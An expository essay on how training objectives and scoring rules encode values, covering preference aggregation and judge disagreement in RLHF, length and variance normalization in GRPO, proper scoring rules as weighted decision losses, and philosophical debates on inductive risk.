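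The exponential case involves three answers. Nearly all of people's comparisons include a popular answer that the original model almost never writes, and the limit prevents training from making that answer common. Training must therefore choose between the other two, which people have rarely compared directly, and it favors one that a tiny minority loves over one that a large majority likes a little. This situation is unusual, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be if developers compare answers drawn from the original model.

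They recommend Nash learning, which doesn't use scores. It trains the model so that people prefer its answers at least half the time to those of any rival model under the same limit. It achieves the guarantee of 2.34 with or without the limit. But in the three-answer example, it always produces A, which 40% of people rank last. A good guarantee for the average person can still leave a large group dissatisfied, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) looks for methods that protect several groups at once.

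### How much judges disagree

These results matter less if judges mostly agree. In *TaP* (2025), human judges agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of answers, compared with 60–75% elsewhere.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections of more than 10,000 pairs of answers each, in which several people had judged every pair. Judges disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where nobody had a strong preference. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and found that length was a factor in about 40% of them. In one case, judges disagreed about whether a question about gold and silver necklaces deserved 356 words or 53. Errors in the answers were a factor in 14% of the sampled pairs from one collection and 24% from the other. Most disagreements seemed to come from taste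 or vague requests rather than careless judging.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. If that figure is typical, two people with identical tastes would agree on only about 68% of pairs. Random error could then explain much of the disagreement that other studies report, though ten people are too few to establish this.

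Zhang and colleagues also found that Bradley–Terry models predicted a clear winner in disputed pairs, with about as much confidence as in pairs where the judges agreed. The models did so even when trained on every judge's choice instead of the majority's. The formula can represent disagreement, since a pair that divides judges evenly should get equal scores, but the models had apparently not learned to recognise which new pairs would divide people.

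### Keeping the spread of opinion

One alternative is to give each answer a range of possible scores. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' versions, the score has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the loss when someone prefers A to B is

−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. In another version, the model gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. A developer can then train the chatbot on a low quantile of the scores, which penalises answers that some judges might strongly dislike.

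They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic. Half of its comparisons favour the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one, and the models had no information about which standard applied. They then had the models score pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful answer the higher score, and how often its scores matched people's judgments of which answer to a harmless question was more helpful.

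| Score | Comparisons used in training | Prefers harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low quantile instead of a single score roughly halved the preference for harmful answers but reduced helpfulness by two percentage points. The improvement came from the quantile, since the average of the range did worse than a single score. Someone still has to choose the quantile, and the researchers tested only the scores, not chatbots trained on them. Zhang and colleagues' own version of this approach was also clearly better than single scores at identifying disputed pairs.

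A developer could also collect more information from each judge. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from the same person, or a choice of the best of three answers, can reveal the mix of opinions under certain assumptions. Response time also contains information about how strongly someone feels. Many existing collections lack the data these methods need, because pooled comparisons don't always record who made them.

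### Grading answers automatically

A program can often check answers to mathematics problems and computer code, so developers can train on the results without human judges. A popular method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Older methods trained a second neural network to predict how well the model would do on each question. GRPO instead uses the average score of several attempts at the question. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saves the memory that the second network would need.

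For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. It then divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the answer and applies the result to every token. Training makes the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely.

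Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that both divisions change what the model learns. If half the answers are right, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. A wrong answer of 100 tokens then gets a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets 0.001. Dividing by length favours shorter right answers, but it also lets a model that keeps failing a question reduce its penalty per token by giving longer wrong answers.

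The division by length seems to have started as a programming habit. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method, and found that all five divided by length even though PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length. Dividing by that length makes the calculation more stable without favouring any block.

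This may have affected how people interpreted a well-known result. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer as it was trained to solve problems, and many observers took the longer answers as a sign that it was learning to reason. On 500 mathematics questions, its right answers averaged about 5,000 characters, up from about 600 before this training, and its wrong answers averaged about 8,200, up from about 1,000. Liu and colleagues argue that the formula may explain part of the growth, though they point out that harder questions also tend to need longer answers.

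### What changed when researchers removed the divisions

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, where "Dr." stands for "done right". They used each version to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. With both versions, answers grew longer as the model improved. They kept growing under GRPO after the improvement had slowed, but levelled off under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on test questions were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same.

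*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also supports the explanation. It found that a similar method produced longer answers when it trained on both right and wrong answers than when it trained only on right ones. But dividing by length can also shorten answers. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in an image, and reports that dividing by length pushed the model to list too few. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to earn a positive advantage, and the division gave each of their tokens extra weight. The developers divided by a constant instead.

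Removing the divisions has little effect on accuracy in small tests. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. It scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without the divisions, and 52.6% in one run of the standard version. The average gain of about 1 percentage point is smaller than the 1.5-point difference between the two runs without the divisions.

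Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. The table shows the sum of the absolute values of the advantages in a group of eight answers.

| Right answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Total without dividing | Total after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 3.00 | 6.93 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 1.75 | 5.29 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A question that the model gets right once in eight attempts counts less than one it gets right half the time: 44% as much without the division and 66% as much with it. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that very easy and very hard questions get larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the single right answer to the hard question, whose advantage is 2.65 instead of 1, but the question's eight answers together still count for less.

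A developer might want to give hard questions more weight, but the formula gives the same extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division on technical grounds, as a way to adapt the size of training steps to the shape of the loss. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing the divisions reduces bias but makes each step noisier.

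### Three ways to average

Another method, DAPO, still divides by the standard deviation, but it averages over all the tokens in a group at once, so every token counts equally. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object that weighting tokens equally makes the balance between right and wrong answers depend on their lengths. If a group has four right answers of 100 tokens and four wrong ones of 300, the wrong answers have three times as much influence. Liu and colleagues' derivation implies that this extra influence is correct, because a long answer's probability depends on more tokens.

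Huang and colleagues average the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, then weight the two averages by the number of answers of each kind. They compared the three rules on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on six tests at the end of training.

| Model and training problems | Average within each answer first | Average over all tokens | Separate averages for right and wrong |
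|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Their rule did best in three of the four comparisons, but most differences were small. The original GRPO rule, in the first column, beat the average over all tokens in three of the four, even though that average is the default in verl, a widely used training program.

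Recent papers follow no common practice. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) keeps both of GRPO's divisions, while *Sample What You Say* (2026) drops both. Of two papers from November 2026, *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* specifies dividing by the standard deviation, and *Mind the Domain Gap* specifies averaging over tokens. *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO to anyone whose model writes longer answers without becoming more accurate.

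A developer who cares about length can also subtract a small penalty for each token. If a right answer earns 1 and each token loses 0.0001, another 1,000 tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points. Users who pay by the token could then argue about whether the penalty is the right size.

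## In what sense a loss function states a value

Any loss function affects which errors a system makes, but that alone doesn't show whose preferences it matches. For forecasts of yes-or-no events, we can identify those preferences exactly, because the standard losses are weighted totals of the harm that errors do to many different users, and the weights follow from the formulas.

### One forecast, many users

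Suppose a forecaster gives frost a probability p, and local councils must decide whether to salt their roads. Salting before a night without frost is a false alarm, and not salting before a frost is a miss. As in the pneumonia example, a council should salt if p is above a threshold c that depends on how bad it considers each error. If we scale the losses from the two errors to add up to 1, a false alarm has a loss of c and a miss has a loss of 1 − c. A council that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 0.1.

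Now suppose there are councils with every threshold from 0 to 1, spread evenly, and all of them use the same forecast. If frost comes, the councils with thresholds above p have left their roads unsalted, at a cost of 1 − c each. If it doesn't come, the councils with thresholds below p have salted for nothing, at a cost of c each. The total cost is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2 if there is a frost, and

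∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2 if there isn't.

This is half the Brier score, the squared difference between p and the outcome. If we instead give each threshold a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), part of the weight cancels and the totals become

∫ₚ¹ dc/c = −log p and ∫₀ᵖ dc/(1 − c) = −log(1 − p),

which is log loss. The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, 11 at 0.1 and 101 at 0.01, so log loss favours users who consider one error far worse than the other. Thresholds between 1% and 10% together count almost six times as much as those between 40% and 50%. Under the Brier score they count slightly less.

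Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, treated all proper scoring rules and all simple two-option decisions with a single method. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) states that every sufficiently regular proper rule for yes-or-no events is a weighted total of the losses from such decisions, each with its own probability threshold for acting, and that every such total is a proper rule. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing the weights. The weight on a threshold can reflect how many users have it or how much they have at stake, so a scoring rule amounts to a guess about who will use the forecast. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that this guess also assumes users act at the right threshold for their costs.

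Log loss is infinite when a forecaster calls an event impossible and it happens, entirely because of the weight it gives to imaginary users with thresholds near zero, who would act on almost any chance of the event. If nobody considers a miss more than a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the thresholds start at about 0.001, and the loss can't exceed 6.9. Langford's complaint that real losses are usually bounded is therefore an objection to including those users.

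They also explain how two proper rules can rank flawed forecasts differently. In the coin example, where the true chance of heads was 0.7, a forecast of 0.88 scored better than one of 0.5 under the Brier score but worse under log loss. The table gives the expected cost for four users who must decide whether to prepare for heads.

| User's threshold | Cost with a forecast of 0.5 | Cost with a forecast of 0.88 |
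|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.280 | 0.180 |
| 0.8 | 0.140 | 0.240 |
| 0.95 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Only users with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.88 act differently on the two forecasts. The higher forecast helps users whose thresholds are below 0.7 and harms those whose thresholds are above it. With equal weights, the total gain is 0.020 and the total harm is 0.016. With log loss's weights, the gain is 0.082 and the harm is 0.115, because log loss gives more weight to extreme thresholds and the harmed users' thresholds are more extreme.

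### What squared error means for quantities

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar interpretation for forecasts of quantities. Suppose each investor is offered the right to a company's profit at a different price and buys if the forecast profit is higher than that price. If the forecast is 30 and the profit turns out to be 20, investors offered prices between 20 and 30 buy and lose the difference between the price and 20. Added up over all prices, their losses come to 50, which is half the squared error.

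Squared error suits a population of investors who face every possible price equally often. Absolute error suits people who make even bets on whether the profit will exceed various levels. Each wrong bet costs the same, so the total cost grows in proportion to the error. Gauss thought that only an arbitrary decision could settle how bad it is for an error to be twice as large. These examples don't settle it either, but they make the answer depend on how people use the forecast, which can be investigated.

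Ehm and colleagues also consider a tax that takes half of all profits and gives no relief for losses. An investor's loss then matters twice as much as a pre-tax gain of the same size, so the matching loss function weights squared overestimates twice as heavily as squared underestimates.

This approach may not extend to events with three or more possible outcomes. Ehm and colleagues report that mathematical results seem to rule out a comparable list of simple decisions for such events. A language model's cross-entropy covers tens of thousands of possible tokens, so nobody can describe the users it implies as neatly as those implied by a frost forecast.

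### Choosing the users

Counting mistakes puts all the weight on a single threshold. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes it as the special case in which the threshold is 0.5, so it suits only users who consider both errors equally bad. Counting mistakes also gives a forecast of 51% the same score as one of 99%.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% used proper scoring rules such as log loss. In criminal sentencing, scoring by accuracy would count wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which Flores and colleagues say conflicts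 with most legal and ethical frameworks.

Medical researchers often prefer AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that if the model's probabilities are accurate, AUC is also an average loss over thresholds, with the thresholds distributed like the model's own forecasts. If a model's forecasts cluster around 2%, AUC mostly measures how well it serves users with thresholds around 2%. If another model for the same disease has forecasts that cluster elsewhere, AUC measures how well that model serves different users, regardless of how the hospital weighs missed cases against false alarms.

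Flores and colleagues propose restricting the Brier score and log loss to a plausible range of thresholds. They tested this on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before they prescribe the preventive drug tamoxifen. An older standard is 1.66%, and a US government task force recommends 3%. A doctor who uses a threshold in that range treats a missed cancer as between 32 and 59 times as bad as an unnecessary prescription.

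Three of the four models had a Brier score of 0.0263. The fourth, which the researchers had trained with an internal threshold of 2%, scored worse, at 0.0415. But for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, its average loss was 18% lower than that of the others. A researcher who used the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the best model for this decision because of errors that matter only at thresholds no real doctor uses, such as prescribing the drug only above a 40% risk.

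A plausible range is also easier to agree on than an exact threshold, because a doctor only has to say which thresholds would clearly be too low or too high. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) recommends choosing the weights from general clinical knowledge, since doctors can rarely name one correct threshold. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a formula with two settings to score AI agents' forecasts of whether they will complete a task. The settings move weight towards low or high thresholds, and when both are 1, the formula reduces to the Brier score.

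### Forecasts that are better for everyone

Forecasters can sometimes be compared without choosing the weights. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting a forecaster's average cost at every threshold. The table for the coin gives this cost at four thresholds. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who drew similar ones in 1977. The area under the curve is half the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster is at least as good for every user, and the second cannot score better under any proper scoring rule. The curves for the two coin forecasts cross at 0.7, so the choice between them depends on the users.

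One set of forecasts of American recessions over 186 quarters came from a survey of professional forecasters, and another came from a formula based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For the current quarter, the professionals had lower loss at every threshold, although the difference was statistically clear only at low ones. For inflation, the professionals did better than a survey of consumers for decisions that depended on whether inflation would exceed a low level, and the consumers did better at high levels. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

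Theory suggests that crossing curves should be rare among ideal forecasters. If two forecasters both report correct probabilities and one has all of the other's information plus more, the better-informed one is at least as good for every user. Real forecasters are seldom ideal, and each usually knows something the others don't. Ehm and colleagues analyzed an artificial dataset, designed to resemble a forecasting survey, in which ten forecasters gave probabilities for 21 world events. One forecaster was better for every user in only three of the 45 pairs.

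### Must scientists make value judgements?

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about a similar threshold, the probability at which a scientist should accept a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that setting it requires an ethical judgement. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Because evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, they must decide whether it is probable enough to accept, and that depends on a value judgement about how serious a mistake would be.

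Rudner's examples are a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. If wrongly passing a toxic drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting a safe one, an inspector should require a 99.9% probability that the drug is safe. If shipping bad buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping good ones, an 80% probability that the buckles are good is enough. Rudner also quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, such as 5%, which scientists use to decide whether a result counts as evidence.

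Critics have attacked the first premise most. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey considered the view that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave acceptance to others. A laboratory that is 99% sure a batch of polio vaccine is safe may be sure enough to test it on animals but not to give it to children, so no single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis suits both uses. If the laboratory reports the probability, each user can apply their own threshold, much as a hospital can with an X-ray classifier.

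Philosophers usually read Jeffrey as endorsing this view. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, points out that Jeffrey was more hesitant, calling it a view we "seem to have been driven to" and one with "great difficulties".

Rudner had already answered the objection in his original paper. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 99% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 99%, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgement. This seems too quick, since someone can be 99% sure of something without separately deciding to accept a claim about how sure they are. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. Publishing a probability is a public act with consequences. If a scientist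 could defend any figure from 1% to 4%, the figure they publish will determine whether doctors with a threshold of 2% treat their patients. Publishing the whole range would leave the judgement to the doctors.

A model that reports only probabilities can still encode values, because real models have errors and the scoring rule used in training influences where those errors fall. The breast cancer model with the internal threshold worked better for doctors whose thresholds were near 2% and worse for others. Its developers would have favoured some users over others even if they had published only probabilities.

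Values can also enter before anyone calculates a probability. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) uses studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that scientists should consider the consequences of error when they choose methods, describe their data and interpret results. Philosophers call this risk of error inductive risk. In a study of whether a chemical causes cancer, for example, a pathologist may have to decide whether a borderline tissue sample shows a tumour, and any probability the study reports will depend on that decision. Counting doubtful samples as tumours makes a harmless chemical more likely to look dangerous, and leaving them out makes a dangerous one more likely to look safe.

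### Practical reasons and ethical effects

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued more broadly in 2024 that learning algorithms can't be free of values even in principle. Data alone never determine which general rule is correct, so every algorithm needs further assumptions, such as a preference for simple rules. Johnson argues that social or political values enter when engineers have to justify these assumptions.

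Sterkenburg considers this argument too quick, because engineers can adopt an assumption simply because they believe it is true of their subject. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues designed a neural network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. They built in the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. They had good reason to think this was true of handwriting, and it helped the network learn.

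Even so, Sterkenburg concludes that other kinds of judgement are unavoidable once engineers build a working system. LeCun's team wanted few misread digits, but their training method needed a smooth loss, so they minimised squared error instead. Sterkenburg calls this choice "epistemically unforced", meaning that truth and evidence didn't require it. Counting every misread digit equally was also unforced. But Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as ethical and social values.

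People who call a choice value-laden may mean that somebody's values were the reason for it, or that it affects things people value. A loss chosen for convenience is nearly always value-laden in the second sense but often not in the first, since an engineer who chooses squared error because it is smooth has a practical reason, not an ethical one. The philosopher Zina Ward, whose distinctions Sterkenburg adopts, regards the second claim as trivial, since any choice that risks error can affect people. For a scoring rule, however, the weights show which users gain and by how much, which few people could guess from the formula.

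### Inferring a loss from past forecasts

In 2005 the economists Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann proposed estimating a loss function from a forecaster's record, which offers an alternative to choosing one for convenience. Their method assumes that the forecaster used the available information well, and estimates the loss function that would make the forecasts optimal. Capistrán Carmona's estimates for the Federal Reserve use the same idea.

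Suppose a shop made ten forecasts of demand. Two were too low by 20 units each, and eight were too high by 10 units each. Suppose also that the manager could not have done better by raising or lowering every forecast by the same amount. If the manager's loss is proportional to the error, each unit too low must have been four times as bad as each unit too high, because four times as many forecasts were too high as too low. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the ratio depends on the total errors instead of the number of forecasts. The high forecasts were over by 80 units in total and the low ones were short by 40, so the ratio is two. The same record therefore implies different preferences depending on the exponent, and anyone estimating those preferences has to choose the exponent or estimate it as well.

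The assumption of competence is a bigger problem. The manager may have set the forecasts a little high because a missed sale is expensive, because her predecessor did, or because she hadn't noticed that demand was falling. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann's method includes a test that can catch some mistakes. If the manager could have predicted her errors from information she already had, no loss of the assumed kind makes her forecasts optimal. But the test can't detect a steady habit of adding 10 units, because it looks the same as a deliberate allowance. Even optimal behaviour may be consistent with several loss functions, as in Kalman's inverse problem.

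Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, bases an example on disaster spending. After severe floods in eastern Australia in 2022, the head of the country's insurance council said that typically 3% of the money spent on such disasters went on prevention and planning, and 97% on cleaning up. Cressie suggests that an agency deciding whether to evacuate low-lying areas could therefore predict a river's peak with the 0.97 quantile, which treats each centimetre too low as 32 times as bad as each centimetre too high.

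A cautious forecast is sensible before a flood, but the spending figures are weak evidence for this ratio, because governments and insurers may be spending the money badly. If the government raised prevention to 20% of spending, the same reasoning would give a ratio of four and a less cautious forecast, even though an unexpected flood could be just as dangerous to anyone still at home.

Cressie also fits the 97% figure to the lopsided exponential loss that Chadha and Schellekens applied to inflation. The resulting ratio of penalties depends on how uncertain the forecast is. If the standard deviation of the river's peak is half a metre, predicting a metre too low is about 280 times as bad as predicting a metre too high. If it is one metre, the ratio is about 14. Residents' views of flooding presumably don't change with the quality of the forecast, so the formula should probably keep the ratio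 fixed and let the forecast vary.

### Asking people and testing decisions

Instead of inferring a loss, one can ask the people affected. Hennig and Kutlukaya saw designing a loss as translating informal aims into mathematics, and their restaurant client helped set the cut-off. This is harder when the people affected disagree. Cressie describes a project on pollution flowing from an Australian river into the Great Barrier Reef lagoon, which calculated the best predictions under various losses and let the decision-maker and interested groups explore the consequences. The hope was that they would agree on a loss, but Cressie thinks such work is more likely to show how much people disagree, which is still useful.

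The decision-maker can combine the groups' losses in a weighted sum, choosing the weights after consulting everyone. This means deciding how much a farmer's loss counts against a tour operator's. The choice resembles the one hidden in a scoring rule, except that the groups know who made it and can object.

Cressie notes that statisticians routinely check whether a model fits the data but have done "very little research" on checking whether a loss is appropriate. He recommends at least reviewing decisions afterwards. For example, a council could look back over a winter and ask residents whether they would rather have had more roads salted and paid higher taxes. He also suggests testing how much is lost when a decision-maker optimises a loss that differs from the true one.

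In the shop with intermittent demand, a disagreement about how bad a missed sale is matters only if it changes how much to stock. If the owner thinks a missed sale is five times as bad as a leftover and the manager thinks it is fifty times as bad, both should stock five items a day, so they don't need to settle the argument. If the owner instead thinks it is three times as bad, the owner should stock one item and the manager still five, so they need to work out what a missed sale costs.
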